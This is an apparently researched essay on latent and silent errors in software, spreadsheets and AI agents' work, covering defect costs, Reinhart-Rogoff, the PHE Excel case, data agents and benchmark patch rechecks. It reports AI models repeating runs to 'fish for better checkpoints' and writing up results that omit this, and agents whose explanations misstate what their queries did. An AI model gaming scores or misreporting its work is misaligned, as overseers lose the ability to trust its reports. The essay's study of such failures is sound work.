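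These results are strong evidence against a hundredfold increase as a general law, but they leave room for a moderate one. Menzies and colleagues set a high bar by requiring the effort in a late phase to exceed the sum of all the earlier phases. The times also varied widely. The slowest tenth of requirements errors took at least 126 minutes when they surfaced in the system test, compared with at least 42 in the first review. Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) found an increase among 7,000 defects in one safety-critical project. The time to fix a defect grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases it had survived, so a defect that lasted four phases took about twice as long to fix as one that lasted a single phase.

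The test covered only short delays. The median project lasted 61 days, so most defects could have stayed hidden for a few weeks at most, whereas half of the Linux bugs lasted more than eight months. The data also stop at delivery and do not separate serious defects from trivial ones. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's curve was already steep before delivery, so the effect should have appeared in their data. That is a fair answer to Boehm, but the data don't show what a defect costs after a year in use.

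The choice of projects may also matter. The Team Software Process aims to remove defects early, and two of the four researchers disclose in the paper that they worked for the institute that developed it. The four researchers don't claim that the result holds elsewhere. They suggest that the effect may persist in very large systems, or that modern tools may have removed it by making old code easier to change.

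### The defenders' reply

Some defenders say the old figures were right for their time. Off the Wall Security's *Why I don't Myth the Old Days* (2023) argues that Pressman's source described a completely different era of software development. Some software is still hard to update. A discussion under the Shape of Code article points out that if a device has no suitable network connection, the maker may have to ask customers to post it back or send someone to visit them.

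One reader with about 35 years in the industry told Bossavit that IBM reports they had once owned agreed with Pressman's figures, at least in order of magnitude. Bossavit asked to see the reports. The reader also argued that a bug obviously costs more after release, because it adds costs for users and the support team to the cost of the repair.

Construx's poster *Software Development's Defect Cost Increase* (2023) says that a defect "contaminates" more of the later work the longer it stays, and that removing errors in requirements and architecture early cuts rework costs by 90–99%. The mechanism is plausible, but the poster is weak evidence for the percentages because Construx is a consultancy that sells software development training.

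In *I ****ing hate Science* (Computer Things, 2021), the programmer Hillel Wayne dismisses the IBM study as non-existent but tentatively concludes that bugs found late do cost more to fix. The bugs that take longest to fix tend to be design mistakes, such as two features that interfere with each other, and these are easier to catch before anyone writes the code.

If so, late discovery and difficult repair may simply have a common cause. The study of dormant bugs gives some support to this. Bugs that stayed hidden past the next version took a median of 19 changed lines to fix, compared with 10 for the others, and the developers who fixed them had made more than twice as many earlier commits. These bugs often involved unusual cases or errors in the order of operations, which are hard to notice and hard to repair. Such a bug might have been just as difficult to fix when it was introduced. Developers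 still fixed the dormant bugs sooner, in a median of 5 days rather than 8, perhaps because they gave them priority, so the number of days a repair takes is a poor measure of the effort.

### Repair, damage and dependent work

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. An old defect can cost money in three ways:

total cost = repair effort + damage done before the repair + cost of redoing work that relied on the defect

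Suppose the billing program that rounds the tax on each invoice the wrong way sends 5,000 invoices a day, and a programmer needs ten minutes to correct the line. If someone notices after one day, 5,000 invoices are wrong. After 30 days, 150,000 are wrong, but correcting the line still takes ten minutes. By then, accountants may have filed a tax return with the wrong totals. Another programmer, puzzled by the missing cents, may have written a report that adds them back, and that report will be wrong once someone corrects the original line.

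Menzies and colleagues measured only repair effort. The reader who defended Pressman mostly counted damage to users, and Construx is concerned with later work. They could all be right about the quantity they had in mind.

A software defect can do great damage even when it is easy to repair. In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, disabled a line in its encryption software that supplied randomness. Restoring the line was easy, but nobody noticed the mistake for nearly two years. During that time, Debian users created encryption keys that attackers could guess, and they later had to replace all of those keys.

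Delay may add much less to the cost of repairing a latent error, unless people build on the faulty work in the meantime. If the date routine fails only on 29 February, finding the fault in January instead of the previous June may add almost nothing. So for someone who supervises an agent, the age of a defect matters less than what depends on the faulty work.

### Defects in code written by AI

Coding agents have not been in wide use long enough for anyone to observe a five-year-old defect in their work, but they have spread quickly. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 29% of GitHub repositories had adopted them by February 2026.

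*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that AI tools had introduced into real projects and found that 105,364 of them (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 28.2% for issues three to six months old and 19.4% for those six to nine months old. Some of the other 77% may have disappeared because someone deleted or rewrote the code for another reason, so they can't all be counted as discoveries. The study also leaves out the best-hidden errors, because it could track only issues that the researchers were able to detect.

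Another approach is to measure how soon anyone changes the code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects and found that people did not modify agents' code sooner than human code in the same projects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) showed how much such comparisons depend on the method. Code from assistants that work under human supervision, mainly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code. At any given age, its lines were changed at about 0.72 times the rate of human lines (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.92). For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the study detected no difference, but it had only enough data to detect a difference of roughly threefold or more.

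The same analysis found no sign that agents' code needs more defect fixes. This is mildly reassuring about the errors that people notice, but it is weak evidence about silent and latent ones, since a line may stay unchanged for a long time either because it is correct or because nobody has examined it.

In a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81% reported a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). They also said that 35% of AI-generated code went into use before their engineers fully understood it. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo (InfoQ, 2026, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*), which sells debugging tools. The survey is weak evidence because it records what managers believe caused the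 incidents, has no comparison with human code, and was run for a company that profits from concern about bugs.

### AI that finds old defects

AI can also shorten the time that defects stay hidden, including defects that people introduced. The usual way to catch defects early is to run tests on each change. Qu instead built a model to detect faulty kernel commits from their text alone. It flagged 92.2% of the 2024 commits that introduced bugs and 1.2% of the safe ones. It also rated the 2006 commit behind the 19-year-old bug as high risk.

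The model's alarms would be less reliable in everyday use than in the test. Qu reports that 98.7% of the flagged commits were faulty, which implies that about half of all commits in the test were faulty. If only 2% of commits are faulty, about 61% of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates (0.922 × 0.02 = 0.0184 true alarms per commit, against 0.012 × 0.98 = 0.0118 false ones), which would still be useful to a reviewer. But the model was trained on bugs that people had eventually found, and Qu warns that it can't catch logic errors that leave no pattern in the text.

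Maintainers still have to fix the flaws that such tools find. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% still had no patch 30 days after disclosure. If AI tools report old flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, the flaws will be found sooner but will remain unpatched for longer after they are reported.

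## Errors in spreadsheets and data analyses

A faulty analysis rarely crashes the way a faulty program sometimes does, so its users usually get no warning that something is wrong. It produces a plausible number, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell whether the calculation left something out. People also start relying on the number right away, so the error has an effect long before anyone suspects it.

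### Five missing rows

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt". They sorted the years 1946–2009 in 20 advanced economies into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP. Average growth was about 3% to 4% in the three groups with less debt, and −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP.

The result became famous while governments were arguing about how fast to cut their debts. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) point out in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* that a budget plan passed by the US House of Representatives cited the result as its only evidence on how high public debt affects growth.

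In the spreadsheet behind "Growth in a Time of Debt", a formula averaged lines 30 to 44, although the list of countries ran to line 49. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The error was not visible in the result, because an average does not show how many rows it includes.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, found the problem when he repeatedly failed to reproduce the published figures. Robert Pollin, one of his professors, at first assumed that Herndon must be wrong, and it took about a month of argument to convince him, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had put their historical data online without saying exactly which series, years and methods the paper used, so a mismatch could have had many innocent explanations. They sent Herndon's group the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013,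 and the group posted its critique on 15 April. Thousands of people had read the paper over more than three years without the error being caught, but outsiders found it within eleven days of receiving the file.

### How much the formula mattered

Popular accounts often blame the whole result on the formula. Herndon and colleagues recalculated average growth in the high-debt group with each problem separately and in combination:

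| What the calculation contains | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All available data, every year counting equally | 2.2% |
| The formula error alone | 1.9% |
| Missing early years for three countries alone | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for every country alone | 1.9% |
| Formula error and missing years | 1.7% |
| Formula error and equal country weights | 1.4% |
| Missing years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
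| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying mistake | −0.1% |

On its own, the formula error accounts for about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points. Of the five countries it dropped, only Belgium's omission affected the high-debt average. Austria and Denmark never had debts that large in the period, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already left out the years in which Australia and Canada did.

Most of the difference comes from the missing years and the weighting acting together, chiefly through New Zealand. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country first and then averaged the countries. New Zealand had only one high-debt year in their sample, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year counted as much as 19 British years with average growth of 2.4%. Somebody also copied the −7.6 into the summary sheet as −7.9. The published average was therefore:

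(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) ÷ 7 = −0.07

Including Belgium's 2.6% as the eighth country brings the overall average to 0.26%. Leaving Belgium out but including New Zealand's high-debt years from 1946 to 1949 raises New Zealand's average from −7.9% to 2.6%, and the overall average to about 1.4%.

Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, accepted the coding error and put its effect at the same 0.3 points. With the missing New Zealand years restored, their own average came to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical series they used for New Zealand's GDP. Checking every cell, they found a few blank entries that could distort formulas, with effects of 0.1 to 0.2 points on some figures. In an earlier response, reproduced in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Reinhart and Rogoff respond to criticism*, they called the coding error "a significant lapse on our part" but denied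 omitting data selectively. They also stressed that their central finding concerned median growth, which was about one point lower above the 90% line. In their corrected post-war figures, that gap is between 0.4 and 1.0 points.

The weighting is harder to call an error than the five missing rows, which anyone can confirm by recounting. Herndon and colleagues consider the weighting inappropriate, but they concede that successive years in one country resemble each other, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand. Two competent economists can calculate the same weighted average and still disagree about whether it is the right one to use.

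### A full spreadsheet

A spreadsheet problem in autumn 2020 was discovered much faster. Public Health England, the agency that counted coronavirus infections in England, collected lists of test results from commercial laboratories. An automatic process loaded them into Excel templates, which supplied data for the public figures and for contact tracers, whose job was to warn people who had been near someone infected. According to the BBC's *Excel*, the agency's developers had chosen an old file format that holds only about 65,000 rows. Each test took up several rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the process omitted any further cases.

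The row limit was a latent error while case numbers were low and became a silent error once they rose. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) puts the loss at 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October. The agency had reported 50,786 cases for those eight days, so nearly a quarter of the combined total was missing. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *How do you lose 16,000 cases of Covid-19?* (2020), the daily total meanwhile hovered around a peak of 7,000. That number was believable, and even welcome, in an epidemic.

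Staff identified the problem overnight on Friday 2 October and had sent every missing case to the contact tracers by 1 am. According to a UK Parliament committee, outsiders first saw signs of it in an unexpected jump in the next day's figures and a notice on the government's dashboard.

Finding a spreadsheet error within a week is quick, but it was too slow for some of these cases. According to the BBC, contacts should ideally be traced within 48 hours of a positive test. Of the missing cases, 11,968 were from the last three days. The other 3,873 had been due by 29 September, so they reached the tracers at least three days late. The patients got their results as normal.

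### Why one error lasted years and the other days

The lost cases were somewhat like a steering error because the shortfall grew, with three quarters of it arising in the last three days, and new data arrived every day for people who needed them. The growth figure stayed at −0.1% after publication. No later event contradicted it, and nobody had to rerun the calculation.

The laboratories also had the test results, so Public Health England could establish within hours which 15,841 cases were missing. There was no second record of the average growth rate of indebted countries, so Herndon had to build one. The agency's statement does not describe what first alerted its staff, so the growing shortfall is only a likely explanation for the quick discovery.

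The Eclectic Light Company blames the episode more on a complete absence of cross-checks than on the file format. One suitable check would have been an invariant, a condition that must always hold in correct data. The number of cases leaving the template must equal the number the laboratories sent in, and comparing the two would have revealed the error on the first day. A similar check of the economists' spreadsheet before the paper was published would have shown that it averaged only 15 of the 20 countries listed.

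### How often people make and miss such errors

These two cases became famous for their consequences, but the slips themselves were ordinary. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong, which is close to the rate for professional programmers, who get roughly 2% to 4% of lines wrong before testing. Specialists found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in use that they examined closely, often for days each.

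The 94% figure calls for caution. Including older audits lowers it to 24% of 367 spreadsheets, according to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), though most of those audits used methods unlikely to catch even half of the errors. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) warns that auditors may be given spreadsheets that someone already suspects, or important ones that colleagues have already scrutinised. Not every error matters, either. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two experienced auditors independently estimated that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one called "show stopper" errors. However, the accounting firm KPMG counted only errors that would make a difference to decision makers, and still found them in 91% of the 22 spreadsheets it checked.

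People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet. In one of these experiments, experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors of varying difficulty. Fewer than 60% of them caught even the simplest, and three of the errors were each missed by more than 90%. Automatic checkers do not solve this problem. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) found two of them, including Excel's own, "almost useless" for flagging errors that people had made naturally.

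Panko found that individual inspectors caught 63% of errors and teams of three caught 83%. If the three team members missed errors independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. The shortfall suggests that inspectors tend to miss the same errors, which matters to anyone who plans to have one AI model check another.

Most people also underestimate how likely they are to have made an error. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 35 business students who had each built a spreadsheet alone to estimate the chance that it contained an error. Their average estimate was 18%, but 86% of them had made one. Fifteen teams of three made errors less often but were still overconfident, estimating a 13% chance when 27% of their spreadsheets contained an error. In an older experiment that Panko describes, nine highly experienced developers built 27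 spreadsheets and said they were "quite confident" in them, though 63% contained errors.

Missing feedback is a plausible cause of spreadsheet developers' overconfidence. Panko cites research on expert bridge players, who learn the outcome of every hand, analyse it, and judge their own accuracy well. Blackjack dealers see many hands too, but they have no need to think about them afterwards and judge their accuracy no better than lay people. Spreadsheet developers rarely test their finished work, so they seldom learn about the errors they left in it. Panko told a second group of students how often earlier students had failed at the same task, but this reduced overconfidence and errors only modestly.

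### From cells to the bottom line

A rate of a few per cent sounds tolerable until a result depends on a long chain of formulas. If each of n formulas is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Error rate per formula | Chain of 25 formulas | Chain of 100 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9%, the laboratory average | 63% | 98% |
| 1.6%, after one inspector finds 60% of the errors | 33% | 79% |
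| 0.7%, after a team of three finds 83% | 15% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

For a chain of 100 formulas to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, the error rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one formula in 2,000. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because some errors cancel out or are too small to matter, and a formula copied down a column counts roughly as one formula. It also understates the problem by treating the remaining errors as ordinary ones, even though inspectors have already removed those that are easiest to see.

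The same arithmetic applies to an agent that selects a table, filters it, joins it to another, groups the result and takes an average. If each of 25 such steps were 99% reliable, about 22% of the analyses would contain at least one error.

### Agents that give wrong answers without a warning

Most tests of data-analysis agents measure how often the answer is right, but for a supervisor it matters at least as much whether a wrong answer comes with any sign of trouble. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs, across three collections of test tasks, of DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results. Despite these checks, the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no failure in 405 of the runs (69.8%). In J3016's terms, a fallback-ready user would have had neither a request to intervene nor an evident failure to respond to.

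The 70% is a share of failed runs, not of all answers. Suppose an agent fails on 20 of 100 tasks, and 14 of those failures are silent. The user receives 94 normal-looking answers, of which 14 (about 15%) are wrong.

*Fail Loudly* also tests a remedy called RADAR, a supervising program that preserves the evidence an agent gathers while exploring the data and validates the agent's work as it runs. RADAR reduced both silent errors and the number of runs that delivered nothing. The second reduction matters because a program could easily avoid silent errors by giving no answer whenever a result was uncertain.

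*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes such errors in business data. A query runs without trouble but groups the records by the wrong key, or omits a filter that should have excluded some accounts. The agent may even write in its explanation that it excluded trial accounts when its query included them. A supervisor who reads only the explanation would approve the work, perhaps with more confidence than if the agent had given none.

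*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) analyses 1,560 runs and sorts the completed but wrong answers by cause. In 57% the agent had a sound plan and the right data but carried out the plan incorrectly, in 31% the plan was wrong, and in 11% the agent looked in the wrong place. In one example of the first kind, a search pattern meant to find a book's publication year matched part of its ISBN instead. Those digits can look like a year, so inspecting the output may not reveal the error.

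### Write-ups that promise more than the results

An agent can also report correct numbers but mislead people about what they mean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a method for training AI models. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% once Epoch corrected for that and excluded improvements outside the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

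Both models had reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which raises the best score through luck. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean, even if the method is useless. The models' working notes show that both recognised this effect, and Fable 5 wrote that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final account mentioned the repeats only briefly and for only some of the measures, and Sol's omitted them.

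The write-ups weren't directly untrue, according to Owen and Bye, but they described the new methods at length and left out that these did little or were not new. It is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but in practice people had to check every result. GPT-6 Astra, a later model whose training data probably included the human method, scored highest by building on part of that method, and didn't mention that either.

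This test covered one research problem, and the models have since been replaced, but their successors still need checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Errors in open-ended research are also harder to count than those in ordinary benchmarks, because without an answer key nobody knows what share of the wrong answers went unnoticed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that many evaluations are limited to narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

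### Replication as substitute feedback

When work gives no sign of an error, someone can redo it and compare the results. How much the comparison reveals depends on how much the second attempt shares with the first. Running Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet again would have produced −0.1% every time. Recalculating the average from the underlying data produces a different number, so a checker can tell that something is wrong but not what, or whose attempt is at fault. Herndon was stuck at that point until he received the working file. His group could then approximately reproduce the published result and change one element at a time.

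Shared code is therefore most useful alongside an independent calculation. On its own, it only lets people look for errors, and inspectors miss about two in five. Shared code can also help agents. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested agents on reusing data from neuroscience experiments, found that they often made assumptions about the data without checking them, sometimes because a variable had an ambiguous name. It advises scientists to publish working analysis code with their data, so that an agent has an example of what each variable means and how to use it. However, an agent may copy any errors in that example.

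Agents make it much easier to repeat an analysis. A second analysis can be finished before anyone acts on the first, rather than three years later by a persistent student. The neuroscience test gives some reason to expect repetition to expose errors, because most errors varied between runs, so runs would often disagree. However, a small group of tasks was consistently difficult. Suppose an agent misreads the same column on 5% of tasks every time, and each run makes random mistakes on 15% of the others. Two runs will both make random mistakes on only about 2% of tasks, and will usually give different answers when they do. On the 5%, both runs will give the same wrong answer. A second run by a different model, or by a person who starts with the raw data, has a better chance of exposing those errors, though Panko's results with teams suggest that even separate people miss some of the same errors.

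Repeating a calculation also does not reveal that the agent calculated the wrong quantity. If a manager needs revenue per customer and the agent reports total revenue, an independent calculation of total revenue will confirm the figure. To catch the error, someone has to compare the request with the definition the agent used, so that definition has to be visible, for example at the top of the result.

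A copy of the final code also would not have exposed the inflated scores in Epoch's test, because the code can be sound even if the selection happened outside it. Checking for such selection requires a record of every run, including those the agent discarded, and the agent should not decide what goes into that record. Epoch's researchers would then only need to count the attempts and rerun the winning method several times. If the method were useless, its advantage would tend to disappear in the new runs.

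People are reluctant to spend time on these checks. Panko estimates that testing spreadsheets properly would take 20% to 40% of the effort of developing them, and reports that developers typically consider the idea crazy. An hour of checking seems even less reasonable when an agent has produced the analysis in two minutes. A sensible compromise is to run quick checks of invariants, such as row counts, on every analysis, and to reserve independent recalculation for results that someone is about to publish, spend money on or build into other work. Accountants have long done something similar with financial records by comparing two separately kept accounts of the same transactions.

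## Coding agents whose patches pass the tests

Programmers already run quick checks on every change, and coding agents get much of their feedback from these checks. A test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with an expected value. A project's test suite may contain thousands of tests. When a test fails, a red mark appears next to the change that caused it, often within minutes, whereas nothing flags a row missing from a spreadsheet.

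### From a proposed change to a merge

Suppose an online shop's developers ask an agent for a function that exports orders to a file in pages of 10 rows. The work typically goes through these steps:

1. The agent makes a separate copy of the code, called a branch, so that its edits do not affect the version in use.
2. It writes the function, along with a test that exports 25 rows and checks that the file contains 25.
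3. It runs the tests. If one fails, the output shows the expected and actual values, and the agent revises the code and tries again. It may do this many times before a person sees anything.
4. It submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add the branch to the main code.
5. The submission triggers continuous integration, in which a server builds the program on a clean machine and runs the whole test suite, including tests that other people wrote years ago for other features.
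6. If a test fails, the agent reads the log and goes back to revising. If everything passes, a reviewer looks at the change and merges it into the main code.

Coding agents can finish their part of the work quickly. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, and the median run took 5.4 minutes.

Now suppose the agent's export function contains a mistake. It works out how many rows to write like this:

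rows exported = 10 × (number of pages − 1) + rows on the last page

With 25 orders, the third and last page has 5 rows, so the function exports 10 × 2 + 5 = 25 orders. With 30 orders, the last page has 10 rows, but the agent numbered the rows from 0 to 9 and used 9 as the count, so the function exports 10 × 2 + 9 = 29 orders.

All the tests pass, including the one with 25 rows, and the reviewer merges the change. The error is latent until someone exports a multiple of ten orders. The export then loses its last row, and the error is silent because a file with 29 orders looks as normal as one with 30. If order counts are evenly spread, this affects one export in ten.

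A supervisor can respond to a failed test without watching the agent work, much as a Level 3 user responds to an alert. If a patch (a set of changes to a program) is wrong but passes the tests, the supervisor gets no signal to respond to.

### Rare situations on demand

Tests have a large advantage over road driving because developers can create a rare situation whenever they like, before anyone depends on the code. A fleet of cars may drive millions of miles before it meets an unusual road closure. A developer who thinks of trying the export function with 30 rows can do so in a fraction of a second, and can set a program's clock to 29 February at any time of year. Carmakers can stage rare events in simulators, but a simulator only imitates the road, while a test runs the actual export function. The test also stays in the suite, so it will catch the same mistake if a later change brings it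 back.

Catching defects early reduces the number that are undiscovered, but only for the kinds of defect that tests can detect. In the earlier illustration, an agent that introduced 0.8 defects a day left about 17 undiscovered at any time. If tests catch three quarters of its defects within minutes and the rest still take 21 days to find, about 4 remain undiscovered (0.2 a day × 21 days = 4.2).

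### The Tampere study of seven agent frameworks

Bai, Waseem and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland looked for security flaws in agents' patches that had passed their tests (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, 2026). They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a language model's work into steps or roles. In 85 tasks the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in the other 65 it had to repair a vulnerability from a real project.

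MetaGPT, ChatDev, AutoGen and AgentCoder divide the work among several agents, with roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. Mini SWE-Agent, Aider and OpenHands use a single agent. Of the 1,050 runs, 20 produced no valid output, which left 1,030. The researchers checked each result at four levels:

| Level | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Is the code valid Python? | Syntax check |
| L1 | Does it work? | Structural checks and the available tests |
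| L2 | Does it contain a known dangerous pattern? | Bandit, a program that examines code without running it |
| L3 | Could an attacker exploit it? | A score from 0 to 100, which rises when outside input and a dangerous operation occur together |

In 252 runs, the code passed L0 and L1 but raised a warning at L2 or L3. One researcher examined every case by hand, and a colleague independently judged a sample of 35, with substantial agreement. They confirmed 170 cases as "silent failures" and dismissed 82 as false alarms. In 39 of the confirmed cases, the agent had attempted a relevant but incomplete defence.

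| Type of failure | Cases | Example | Mean L3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: a necessary protection is missing | 82 (48.2%) | Keeping a dangerous command that was in the original code | 10.7 |
| Introduction: the patch adds a new vulnerability | 52 (30.6%) | Writing a password or signing key into the code | 8.0 |
| Inadequacy: the protection is there, but attackers can get around it | 36 (21.2%) | Checking a file path as if it were ordinary text | 17.7 |

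In one error of omission, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input and ran it. The agent renamed some variables and limited the input's length, but kept the command. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. The error is latent because the vulnerability causes no harm until an attacker finds it. The researchers rated 22 of the 170 cases as critical. They warn that an inadequate defence can be riskier than none, because a reviewer who sees it may assume the problem is solved.

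The frameworks with several agents produced 115 of the 170 failures. A reviewer agent was active in most of those 115 but rarely pointed out the flaw. In one example, the planner left out a restriction on which files a user could open, the engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked that the function was complete and approved it. The study can't be used to work out what share of flaws AI reviewers catch, because any flaw that a reviewer caught and an engineer then fixed would not be among the 170.

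Every agent, including the reviewers, ran on the same model, which may have given them the same blind spots. On 26 tasks, three or more frameworks left the same type of vulnerability, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. Bai and colleagues caution that similar prompts or the tasks themselves could also explain the overlap.

The model was GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024 and is small and weak by current standards, so the failure rate does not describe current agents. The figure of 170 out of 1,030 also does not estimate how often GPT-4o-mini fails this way in practice, because the researchers chose tasks to reveal different types of failure. The reason the flaws got through probably still applies to current agents. Passing the tests is no evidence that a program can withstand malicious input if none of the tests try it.

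### Benchmark patches, checked again

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, provide better evidence on stronger models. The best known for coding agents is SWE-bench. It gives an agent a problem reported in a real Python project, and counts the problem as solved if the agent's patch passes tests associated with the human fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that 93 professional developers helped screen.

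Several groups have rechecked patches from such benchmarks. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual check of patches by a GPT-4 agent. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compares patches from three agents with the human fixes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies stronger tests to patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The newest check, in *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers five benchmarks and models such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

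| Re-examination | Patches | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What's in a Benchmark?* | 251 from SWE-Agent with GPT-4 | Manual analysis | 12.75% were wrong but passed |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Passing patches from three agents | The project's full test suite, then a comparison with the human fix | 7.8% failed the full suite; an estimated 11% were wrong |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents | Stronger tests for each task | 19.8% rejected |
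| Yao and colleagues | 4,487 passing patches from 2026 models | New tests aimed at each patch | 34.4% rejected |

The later checks were more thorough, and Yao and colleagues included benchmarks with longer tasks, so the increase down the table does not show that agents are getting worse. Ordinary continuous integration would also have caught some of these errors. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed, and the 7.8% in the second row are patches that would have failed the project's full test suite.

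One of the wrong patches was for the mathematics library SymPy, which gave a false warning about imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off. This removed the false warning but also the correct one, so the library accepted invalid points without a message.

Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the patches they had rejected and found wrong logic in 47. Another 35 handled the main case but missed unusual ones. Only one had an off-by-one error like the one in the export function. In a task from the web framework Django, the program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

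Yao and colleagues had an AI agent list each task's requirements and write tests for any that the patch seemed to violate. The agent kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. Another agent discarded tests for anything the task had not required. By this standard, the models' overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. Some violations were obscure, such as a list operation that failed only when a list was assigned to itself in reverse. Others were blatant, such as a patch that was supposed to make a compressed file smaller but cut off the end, leaving a file that could not be opened. That patch passed the official test because the test compared only file sizes.

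Tests can also reject good work. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, partly because Verified was "increasingly contaminated" (models had seen its material in training). Models' pass rate on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Many had tests that required details the task never mentioned. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to an AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to human engineers.

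Those shares are small beside the 34.4% of patches that Yao and colleagues rejected, but OpenAI counted tasks with visibly thin tests, while the TestJack agents checked each patch for any error. A test suite that looks adequate to an experienced engineer can evidently still let many faulty patches through.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A project's maintainers judge a patch on more than whether it passes the tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR used this figure to correct for the strictness and inconsistency of reviewers. After the correction,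 maintainers would still not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests.

A rejection in this experiment did not always mean an error. Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and some because the code was badly written. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

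More recent models still fall short of maintainers' standards on difficult tasks. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and specified what would make them refuse a patch. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set. On the hardest 50 tasks, it scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Cognition, the company that made the benchmark, also sells a coding agent, and has since moved to a new version of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7% on its Senior SWE-Bench, which counts only "tasteful" solutions. Each model solved 33 tasks, but only 13 tasks were common to all three.

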